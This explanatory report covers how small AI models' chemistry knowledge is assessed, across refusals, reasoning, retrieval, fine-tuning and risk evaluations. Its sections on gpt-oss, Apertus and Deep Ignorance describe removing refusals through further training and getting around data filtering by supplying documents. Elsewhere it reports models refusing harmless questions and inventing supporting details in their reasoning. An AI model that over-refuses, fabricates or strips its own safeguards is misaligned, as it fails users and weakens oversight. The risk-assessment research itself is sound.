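Refusal rates vary widely between models. When Wang and colleagues asked how to make harmless compounds, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash never did. A chemistry test made of such questions would mostly measure each developer's refusal policy. The effect was smaller in ChemBench, where Mirza and colleagues note that safety mechanisms made scores on some topics slightly too low.

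Small open-weight models seem to refuse harmless questions less often. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters refused 2.0% of harmless prompts on a test of excessive caution, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 refused 0.8%. Those prompts were not specifically about chemistry, so an assessor still has to check whether a model refuses harmless chemistry questions. One way is to compare its score on those questions with its score on questions from other fields that a larger model answers correctly just as often. Suppose a small model answers 60% of the questions from other fields correctly. On questions about cleaning products, it answers 25% correctly and declines 40%. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 25 to 65% on cleaning products, so refusals alone could explain the shortfall.

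Refusals are hard to count accurately, particularly in small models that ramble. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), on cultural questions, used a list of stock phrases and a 4-billion-parameter model to detect refusals. In a check of 500 responses labelled as refusals, 27.2% contained a real answer. Correcting for such mistakes reduced the apparent loss from safety training in a 1.9-billion-parameter model from 20.5 points to 1.9. An assessor should therefore read a sample of the supposed refusals before relying on the count.

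### Thinking longer about a missing fact

Longer reasoning should help if a model has the facts but uses them badly. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether it also helps with recall. The study first appeared in September 2025 and covers 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and six open-weight models with roughly 7 to 22 billion parameters. None had access to search or other tools. The questions came from three tests:

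- SimpleQA, with a sample of 800 questions.
- FACTS Parametric, with 600 questions of the kind that many people ask.
- FRAMES, with 824 questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only when sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise. They then made the models reason longer by raising an effort setting or a token limit, or by adding "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop.

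More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. The clearest gains came from the two Gemini 2.5 models, whose smallest token limits had cut their reasoning off midway. More reasoning did change how often the models tried to answer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly was 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. The error rate of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 instead fell by over 12 percentage points, almost entirely because it declined more often.

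GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions when told to answer only if sure, so Zhao and colleagues had to drop that instruction for these two models. The researchers recommend reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

Their explanation for the flat accuracy starts from the fact that a model's parameters do not change while it reasons. Everything it writes depends on the question, the parameters and chance, so its reasoning cannot contain more information about the right answer than the parameters do. For facts that nobody can infer from other facts, this limits accuracy:

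accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m

Here m is the number of equally likely answers, and I is the number of bits of information the parameters hold about which one is right. If a minor dye works could have opened in any of 128 years, log₂ m is 7. A model with no information about the date can then be right at most 1/7 of the time, or 14%, however long it reasons. This limit is loose, since random guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time. With 3 bits of information, the limit rises to 4/7, or 57%.

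The claim that a model can't recall what it never stored is close to a truism, and the formula does not show which facts a particular model lacks. The formula also covers only arbitrary facts. A melting point is not completely arbitrary, because larger and more symmetrical molecules tend to melt at higher temperatures, so a model may be able to estimate a rough value by reasoning.

Switching reasoning off entirely gives more useful evidence for judging small models. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results for a small model and a large one, with the declined share calculated from the other two shares.

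| Model and test | Reasoning | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion, SimpleQA | Off | 3.8 | 77.1 | 19.1 |
| | On | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, FRAMES | Off | 8.3 | 64.3 | 27.4 |
| | On | 17.0 | 37.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | Minimal | 20.1 | 24.5 | 55.4 |
| | On | 41.4 | 14.9 | 43.7 |

Reasoning doubled GPT-5's score on SimpleQA, so GPT-5 must have stored many facts that it could not produce immediately. It did not improve the small model's score on the same test, but the small model answered "I don't know" more often. It did double the small model's score on FRAMES, presumably because the model had stored some of the component facts and needed reasoning to combine them.

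Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in models designed to reason. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of those it had not stored. In Li's comparison of 30 models with and without reasoning, reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, but the gain disappeared at the most obscure level.

If reasoning leaves a small model's score on single-fact chemistry questions unchanged, the most likely explanation is that the model lacks the facts, but it may also have stored facts that it can't recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had stored but could not recall even with reasoning reached 33%. Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text up to the answer. This test can catch these cases, and an assessor could apply it to a chemistry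 handbook. Longer reasoning can also make a model more cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points with reasoning on, which Li thinks is largely due to refusals.

### Chemistry problems where reasoning helps

Reasoning helps much more when the answer can be worked out from the question. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b made more errors on SimpleQA but did better on MolecularIQ's questions about molecular structure. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025), reasoning models correctly answered 50 to 57% of 816 short-answer organic chemistry questions, while other models answered 3 to 7%.

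Those were different models, so some of the difference may come from other aspects of their training. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) compares two versions of one model whose training differed only in whether the examples included reasoning. The version trained with reasoning did better on most tasks, though the gains were modest for naming compounds and predicting reaction products.

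Giving a model a calculator helps separate weak arithmetic from weak chemistry. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's lighter models, scored 88% on identifying the functional groups in a molecule and 80% on counting its rings, but got the molecular weight right to within 1% only 23% of the time. A model with this pattern probably knows the atomic weights but loses track while counting or adding. If its score rises sharply with a calculator, the original score understated its knowledge of chemistry. For several models, the gap between arithmetic-heavy and other questions also narrowed with longer reasoning.

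Reaction mechanisms, the sequences of steps by which bonds break and form, should suit reasoning because each step follows from the one before. Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion total parameters on mechanisms. On problems from an advanced textbook, it reproduced the whole sequence exactly in 8.3% of cases, compared with 5.1% for a specialised model. The low figure partly reflects strict scoring, since a model that gets each step right 78% of the time will get all the steps of a ten-step mechanism right only about 8% of the time. Scoring each step separately would show whether the model lacks the chemical knowledge or makes occasional slips.

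Predicting whether a reaction will work is different, because it depends on experimental results that a model has to have seen. Wang and colleagues tested language models on unpublished results from their own laboratory, with 80 reactions in each of eight classes. Half of the reactions had succeeded. Longer reasoning did not significantly improve the predictions and sometimes made them worse. A simple statistical model fitted to the laboratory's data beat every language model in seven of the eight classes. The statistical model had information the language models lacked, so the language models' errors are more likely to come from missing knowledge than from weak reasoning, even in some of the largest models available.

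### What invented answers look like

Small models seldom leave a question blank when they don't know the answer. Of the questions they did not get right at Li's three most obscure levels, the smaller Gemma models gave wrong answers to 89 to 97%, compared with an average of 11% for Claude models. How often models answer wrongly also depends on the kind of fact. Wrong answers made up 37 to 47% of responses to questions about founding years, since almost any four-digit number makes a plausible year, but less than 1% for capital cities. Models probably make up melting points and densities for the same reason.

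The smallest models that Smith and colleagues tested reused the same surnames and even the same book, but somewhat larger ones made errors that are harder to spot, such as citing a real paper with the wrong journal or year. The checker fully confirmed 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and could not verify 42%. The other 28% fell in between and included real papers with false details. This middle group was about 15% for the version with 405 billion parameters.

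In chemistry, the equivalent would be a model giving a real compound another compound's boiling point, or giving several unrelated compounds the same round number. An assessor who records the wrong answers, not just their number, can look for these repetitions. They suggest the model is filling in a typical value, and an arithmetic slip would not produce them.

A model's written reasoning can make an invented answer more convincing. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details until it was fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. Across the SimpleQA errors they examined, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. Detailed reasoning is therefore not evidence that the model knows the answer.

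### Models' confidence in their own answers

An assessor can't reliably identify wrong answers from Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters by asking how confident it is. Cacioli asked it 1,000 trivia questions and had it rate its confidence in each answer. It gave a near-maximum rating 97.7% of the time but was right only 57.2% of the time. Given one right answer and one wrong one, its ratings would favour the right one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity managed about 80%, so the model holds information about its reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

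Fine-tuning raised the figure for stated confidence to 77% but lowered accuracy on trivia by 7.5 points. Cacioli's original plan for the experiment had failed, and this success came from a later change, so it needs replication.

Asking the same question repeatedly is more informative. When Cacioli asked a model 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, it was right every time on 48% and wrong every time on 36%. Results were mixed on 15%, and these are the facts that a different prompt or longer reasoning seems most likely to recover. But an assessor needs the correct answers to use this check, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

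Larger models do better, but they also tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence rose with accuracy overall, and more closely in reasoning models, but changed too little with question difficulty. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were up to 60% confident in some of their own wrong answers but had almost no confidence in wrong answers that came from the user.

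For chemistry, the main evidence is that the leading models in ChemBench were overconfident. There seems to be no comparable chemistry test of small models. Since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma can hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on ordinary trivia, it is unlikely to do better on the properties of obscure compounds.

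## Testing whether search or further training fills the gap

A closed-book score measures a model on its own, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add search, documents or further training. Search can supply many of the facts a small model lacks, although small models use what they find less well than large ones do. Further training has taught small models to read and write chemical structures and to predict the products of common reactions. There is much less evidence that it teaches them rare facts.

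### How retrieval works

In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Suppose a user wants the melting point of an obscure dye:

1. Before any question arrives, someone collects documents, and a program cuts them into passages of up to a few hundred words.
2. The program indexes the passages. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. A semantic index turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
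3. The user asks for the melting point. The retriever, the part of the system that searches, compares the question with the index and ranks the passages.
4. The program copies the top few passages into the prompt, next to the question.
5. The model reads the prompt and writes an answer.

Search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model starts the next conversation without the melting point unless the program finds the passage again. But with the passage in its prompt, the model can read the melting point instead of recalling it, and in ChemEval general models were already good at extracting facts from chemistry papers. Even the models in *Deep Ignorance*, whose developers had removed a subject from the training data, could use documents on that subject in their prompts.

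In a more flexible version, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again if they don't help. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) describes how to teach small models to do this. In its system, a separate step reads the documents, with instructions to use only them and to report when none is relevant. These instructions address a common failure, in which a model finds nothing useful and makes up an answer anyway.

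### Chemistry questions with documents

The broadest test of retrieval in chemistry is ChemRAG, which Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*, ran on eight models. They assembled about 101 million passages from six sources:

- Semantic Scholar, for full-text chemistry papers (32.7 million passages)
- Wikipedia (29.9 million)
- PubMed, for abstracts in biomedicine (23.9 million)
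- PubChem, for records of individual molecules (14.6 million)
- United States patents (143,000)
- OpenStax, for open textbooks (5,521)

Each model answered 1,932 questions from four existing tests, once without passages and once with the five highest-ranked passages. The table gives the average score in both conditions and the change on each test.

| Model | Average alone | Average with passages | School and college chemistry | Calculations | Multiple-choice molecule and reaction tasks | Open-ended molecule and reaction tasks |
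|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.4 | 30.7 | +9.3 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +17.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 16.2 | 22.1 | −2.6 | −2.1 | −1.5 | +30.1 |
| ChemLLM, 7 billion | 21.9 | 19.1 | +5.6 | −6.7 | −6.8 | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion | 24.4 | 24.6 | +2.0 | +0.8 | −6.3 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 30.2 | 37.7 | −1.3 | +7.6 | +2.0 | +21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.6 | 38.0 | +3.6 | −0.9 | +14.0 | +16.8 |
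| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 50.7 | −0.7 | +3.6 | +7.8 | +24.4 |
| o1 | 50.0 | 58.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +16.8 | +13.5 |

Zhong and colleagues report an average gain of 17.4% relative to each model's starting score, but the average gain in percentage points is only about 5. On the open-ended tasks, answers that resemble the right one earn credit, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half the answers were correct.

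With passages, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the 70-billion version did without them, so passages can make up for a large difference in size. But they did not close the gap when both models had them, because the larger one gained more. On average, the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained 2.4 points and the other four gained 8.2. On the multiple-choice molecule and reaction tasks, all four small models did worse with passages, while the other four all did better.

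Retrieval failed for several reasons, and only some of them have to do with the size of the model.

The passages held nothing new for GPT-4o and o1, which already answered 75% and 86% of the school and college questions correctly. Adding the passages lowered both scores slightly.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got about 3% of the textbook calculations right with or without documents. A passage can supply a formula or an atomic weight, but the model still has to do the arithmetic.

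GPT-3.5 scored 56.7 on the open-ended tasks when it could search only the patents, but 45.8 when it could search all six sources, including the patents, because the retriever ranked other passages above them. Patents may have done so well partly because some of the test questions come from patent data. Retrieval is harder still because chemists write the same molecule in several notations. A question may contain a SMILES string while the relevant paper uses only the English name, and none of the retrievers in the study could match the two.

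**Answering the question required data on similar reactions.** To predict a reaction's yield, a chemist would look up the yields of reactions of the same type. A retriever that compares meanings tends to return similarly worded passages about the same compounds instead.

Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 between 1 and 15 passages. On two of the four tests, its score rose at first and then fell as irrelevant text accumulated.

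Some of the small models' losses may come from scoring faults. The distilled DeepSeek model often ignored the required answer format, and the software had trouble reading its answers. Every model in the study is also old. The two Llama models date from 2024, and small models have since become much better at following instructions, so repeating the experiment with newer models of the same size would probably show larger gains.

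### Small models with search on general facts

More recent evidence comes from tests of general facts. Small models working alone answer few SimpleQA questions correctly, and in *KoSimpleQA* (2025) no version of Gemma 3 reached 10%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version of the test, is also hard for the best large models working alone, but they score almost perfectly with search and other tools. The answers to such questions are on the web, so a model that can search well hardly needs to have stored them.

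Those near-perfect scores came from large models. For a model near the top of the small range, the best evidence is Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. One of its tests, LitQA, consists of questions that usually require a particular biology paper to answer. Meta gave four models a tool for searching a collection of papers, and their scores rose sharply. The 32-billion model did about as well as Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. But the test made searching easier than it is in practice, because Meta had included every paper needed to answer the questions.

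Much smaller models can use search too, but their results vary widely. *LMMR* (2026) gave eight models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters the same retriever and 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Exactly right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 | 21.0 |
| Hunyuan | 1.8 | 30.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 31.7 |
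| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 46.0 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 | 46.6 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 57.2 |

The scoring counts an answer in slightly different words as wrong. That may explain part of SmolLM3's low score, but the spread between models is too wide for wording to explain all of it. Granite got more than twice as many questions right as SmolLM3, although both have 3 billion parameters. A better retriever made much less difference. The one in *LMMR* raised scores by 1 to 3 points over a simpler method, while the best and worst readers were 36 points apart. An assessor who knows a model's size and closed-book score therefore still can't predict how it will do with search, and has to run the test.

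Search can also make a model less accurate. *SealQA* (2025) uses questions on which search engines tend to return conflicting or unhelpful pages. On questions whose answers never change, GPT-4.1 mini got 20.3% right without search and 12.7% with it, apparently because the search results led it to abandon correct answers. On questions whose answers change quickly, search raised its score from 3.1% to 12.5%. Its stored answers to these questions were nearly always out of date, so even poor search results were an improvement.

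These results suggest three things that still limit a small model with search:

- **Finding the right source.** The model has to write a good query, and the source has to be in the collection or on the open web. Much of the chemical literature is behind paywalls.
- **Judging it.** Two databases may give different melting points for the same dye, perhaps because one measured an impure sample. A model that knows little about the dye has no way to tell which is more plausible.
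- **Combining several.** Choosing a solvent for a new dye may take a solubility table, a safety sheet and a paper on a related compound. One misreading can spoil the result.

Stored knowledge helps with all three, so a small model's ignorance still matters once it has web access, though less than its closed-book score implies. Developers may also narrow the difference by design. *Search From the Start* (2026) builds searching into pretraining, for models as small as a few hundred million parameters. If small models learn to look facts up from the beginning, developers will have less reason to make them store facts, and closed-book tests will become a poorer guide to how the models perform in use.

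### Models trained specially for chemistry

Further training, unlike retrieval, changes the model's parameters. Developers can have the model read more text on a subject (continued pretraining) or learn from example questions with answers (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning suits chemistry fairly well because software can instantly check whether a structure matches a name.

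The early chemistry models had mixed results. ChemLLM, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 21.9 on the ChemRAG questions without documents, lower than the general-purpose Llama with 8 billion. In *MiST*, Bran, Xie and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce ChemLLM's published accuracy of over 88% on predicting a product's starting materials. ChemDFM, with versions of 8 and 13 billion parameters, handled molecules clearly better than general models.

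The gains since then are large. In *Chem-R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on nine kinds of chemistry task and compared it with other models. One of these was ether0, the 24-billion-parameter model from *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, which was trained to reason about molecules mainly through reinforcement learning. The table shows results for seven of the nine tasks.

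| Score (%) | Llama 8B, before | Chem-R 8B, after | ChemDFM 13B | ether0 24B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a structure from a systematic name | 0 | 49 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Designing a molecule to fit a description | 0 | 42 | 42 | 30 | 29 |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 0 | 82 | 31 | 65 | 4 |
| Working back from a product | 0 | 39 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Choosing a reagent from a list | 26 | 69 | 37 | 21 | 27 |
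| Properties of a molecule (yes or no) | 47 | 87 | 78 | 64 | 56 |
| Whether a reaction gives a high yield (yes or no) | 26 | 85 | 32 | 3 | 35 |

After further training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had scored zero on four of these seven tasks outperformed one of Google's best closed models of the time on all seven. Anyone who judged the model by its original scores would have badly underestimated what it could do after that training.

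The yield results are less impressive than they look. The questions are yes-or-no, so random guessing would get about half right, but Chem-R got only 11% after the first stage of its training. Either the scoring software couldn't read most of its answers, or the model kept giving the same answer when the other was usually correct. In the second case, a model could score close to 90% by always giving the more common answer, and Chem-R's 85% would not show any knowledge of yields. The 3% for ether0 almost certainly reflects a mismatch in format. The same caution applies to the property questions, which are also yes-or-no.

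The results on names and reactions are more convincing, because a model is unlikely to guess a whole structure correctly. Wang, Chen and colleagues emphasize teaching the model to reason like a chemist, but in their own comparison more of the improvement came from the first stage of training, which used plain questions and answers without any reasoning. After that stage alone, the model scored 52% on names, 83% on reaction products and 40% on working backwards from a product, all slightly above the finished model. Adding reasoning raised the score on choosing reagents from 55% to 69%, and it also makes the answers easier for a chemist to check.

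Some of what Chem-R learned carried over to new tasks. Its training had not included modifying molecules to make them dissolve better, but it succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 10% for the original Llama. Its results don't show how it would do on new experiments, like the unpublished reactions on which general language models did badly, because its reaction questions came from public collections that chemists have used for years.

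### Which skills reasoning training needs

The zeros in the Llama column raise a practical question about reinforcement learning. If a model never gives a correct answer, the scoring program never has anything to reward, and the model can't improve. Bran and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with two general models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They argue that a model needs two things before reasoning training in chemistry can work:

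- **Symbolic competence**, the ability to read and write chemical notation.
- **Latent chemical knowledge**, which means that the right answer is already among those the model might give, even if it rarely does.

The test of symbolic competence uses valid SMILES strings and copies with some characters deleted. A competent model should assign higher probability to the valid strings. The score is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by their pooled standard deviation. A score of 0 means the model can't tell the groups apart, and at 2 they hardly overlap. The original 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.96, and after further training on chemistry texts and exercises it scored 1.65.

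The next table gives accuracy at the start, after the extra chemistry training, and after reinforcement learning on each task. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering on every task except turning names into structures.

| Accuracy (%) | 3B: start | 3B: extra chemistry | 3B: reinforcement | 7B: start | 7B: extra chemistry | 7B: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure from a systematic name | 0.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
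| Product of a reaction | 0.0 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 0.2 | 25.2 | 29.8 |
| Type of a reaction | 10.9 | 17.5 | 46.8 | 12.1 | 30.1 | 63.9 |
| Crystalline material to a specification | 44.4 | 46.6 | 70.5 | 43.5 | 57.0 | 73.1 |

(The paper's abstract gives a rise from 10.9% to 63.9% in naming reaction types, but the first figure belongs to the smaller model and the second to the larger.)

Reinforcement learning added a lot to the last two tasks and almost nothing to the first, which the model had already learned from examples. It did not help with predicting products unless the model had the extra chemistry training first. The 7-billion-parameter model got 0% right after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 29.8% when the extra chemistry training came first. The paper's headline gain of "up to 29%" probably comes from this result, and if so, the gain is in percentage points.

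Training that improved performance on one task sometimes worsened it on another. After reinforcement learning on reaction types, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reaction products fell from 25.2% to 12.6%.

These results fit Zhao, Hooi and Ng's argument that reasoning can't recover a fact the parameters don't hold. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at using what it has learned, so it could help with many of the rules and patterns of chemistry. It would not supply the melting point of a dye the model had never read about. Learning that number probably takes text that repeats it many times.

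None of the tasks in the two tables directly tests facts of this kind. The nearest evidence is the 3-billion model's score on ChemBench, which rose from 35.1% to 45.4% after the extra chemistry training. The score rose most in physical chemistry, by 18 points, and least in toxicity and safety, by 5. Questions about toxicity often depend on measured results that a model has to memorize, while much of physical chemistry follows from rules. These results fit the idea that training improves skills faster than factual knowledge, but they come from one small model on one benchmark.

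The extra material came to roughly 4 billion tokens, only about 0.2% of the pretraining data for the smallest version of Gemma 3 in the tables above. A university group could therefore close part of the gap in chemical skills without training a new model from scratch.

Bran and colleagues also propose using symbolic competence to predict how well reasoning training will work. They put the minimum score for success at about 1.5, and found correlations of 0.60 and 0.64 between a model's score before reinforcement learning and its accuracy afterwards. By this measure, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model (2.32) is a much better starting point than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (1.09), and ether0's developers had built on the Mistral model. The evidence for the threshold is thin because it comes from variants of two models in one family, and the score was a poor predictor for crystals. But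 an assessor could use symbolic competence to estimate how easily someone could improve a model's chemistry, which a closed-book score does not measure.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Chemistry models show what researchers can achieve for legitimate purposes. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI studied the same issue from the side of misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how capable a determined attacker could make gpt-oss by training it further, and whether the result would exceed what other models already offered. Earlier open-weight releases had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to the risk of a model that anyone can change.

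OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. It then acted as that attacker, using the 120-billion-parameter version, and did not release the resulting models.

The tests covered biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues report no separate results for chemistry, although OpenAI's risk category is called "Biological and Chemical". They compared the modified models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. They also compared the modified models with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but only in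 biology.

In biology, further training raised the scores substantially. The modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and below it on the other three. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched the released version, tested without web access.

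In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The modified model improved slightly on professional-level exercises, by less than the margin of error, and did no better than o3 on any test. No model could complete the longer exercises on simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals, which added no knowledge, and to web access, which supplied facts from outside the model. Training on biology itself seems to have added less, although the study did not separate the contributions precisely. The researchers acknowledge that extra pretraining on biology documents, which they did not try, might have improved the model further, though they had some evidence that it would not bring quick gains. OpenAI had roughly halved several sources of biology text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet the model did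 about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the "High" level in either category, even after this training. OpenAI released the models. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing the frontier.

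The study probably understates the worst cases of the other open models, and so overstates the added risk from gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give those models the same training. Other weaknesses could bias the result in either direction. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins, some had margins of error of several points, and a real attacker might find a better method. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the "High" level. The baselines have changed since 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of a release today.

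The study didn't include gpt-oss-20b, the version that fits on a gaming graphics card. OpenAI reasoned that the larger version was more capable, and a finding that it was below the threshold probably applies to the smaller one too. But the study didn't measure how much a small model gains from search and further training, and that gain could be larger than the bigger model's because the small model starts with less knowledge.

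### What later developers have tested

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that ordinary tests give only a lower limit on what a modified model can do, so developers need to test a model after adversarial fine-tuning before releasing its weights. Some developers have not done this.

Meta released its 32-billion-parameter programming model without testing whether fine-tuning would fill its knowledge gaps. It assumed that a potential misuser would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore fine-tuning in later assessments. The model scored 64.6% on the WMDP chemistry questions, compared with 73.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta concluded that the release added no significant risk to what was already available. But its assumption about misusers is weak for an open-weight model, since one expert can publish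 a modified version for everyone else to download.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of medium-sized open models. The developers tested versions without refusals on a small set of cases involving chemical, radiological and explosive weapons. The answers looked realistic, but none was sufficient on its own or went beyond what is already on the web. The developers judged the models safe to release. They assumed that a misuser would only ask the model questions, so they did not test search or further training in the subject.

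Reflection AI rated the chemical-weapons risk of Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model, as "Limited" in November 2026. The main chemistry score behind that rating was Beam's 62.4% on WMDP. The 13 open models in the comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. One of them was Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, so a model that fits on a gaming graphics card when compressed is at most 20 points behind the best open model on this test. Reflection AI took the model's preferred option directly, without letting it reason or look anything up. A score measured this way is useful for comparing stored knowledge but is a poor estimate of the worst case.

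An assessor can test a small model's chemistry knowledge without using hazardous material. The model would answer the same harmless questions on its own, with a search engine, and after ordinary training in chemistry, with a larger model for comparison each time. If the gap between the two models shrinks sharply with search or training, the closed-book score measured a limitation that a user can easily change.

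## Removing a subject from the training data on purpose

A small model's gap in chemistry is usually an unintended result of its size and training data. A developer can also create a gap on purpose by deleting the text on a subject before pretraining, which researchers call filtering. The best evidence on filtering comes from biology, and it shows that a deliberate gap can withstand further training much better than the usual safeguards do, but a user can still get around it by giving the model a document on the subject.

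### The Deep Ignorance experiment

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove the biology in WMDP, which is harmless but related to biological weapons. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a mixture of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked questions.

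The filter has two stages:

1. **A keyword list.** A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the target subject, and after further checks 6,178 terms remained. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and judges which ones really concern the subject.

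The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the keyword list flags. That removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (roughly 34 million out of 410 million) and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. The weak filter treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the final mixture, where it deleted 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues replaced those documents with flagged ones that the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on about as much science. Even when they used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

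| Score (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Target biology, options never shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

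The two biology tests are the stricter versions of WMDP that the same researchers made to block shortcuts. Random guessing scores 25% on either. Filtering lowered scores to about that level on the test that never shows the options together, but not on the multiple-choice test. After correction for guessing, the multiple-choice scores were 24% for the unfiltered model, 14% for the strongly filtered one and 12% for the weakly filtered one, so about half of the measured knowledge remained after filtering. Some of what remained may be general biology that helps to rule out wrong options.

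General scores hardly changed, which is surprising given how crude the filter was. In a test on labelled documents that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. Adding the classifier did not prevent odd mistakes, because O'Brien and colleagues had set it to delete anything slightly suspicious. The filter removed a news item on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from copying.

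The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model got about half of the original WMDP biology questions right, while the open models in Meta's comparison scored between 78% and 86%. Nobody has published a comparable experiment in which the unfiltered model scores that high.

### Why the experiment shows cause

The filtered and unfiltered models have the same design, size and training settings, and were trained on the same number of tokens. They differ only in their training data, which must therefore explain any difference in scores that is too large to be chance. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, stresses this point.

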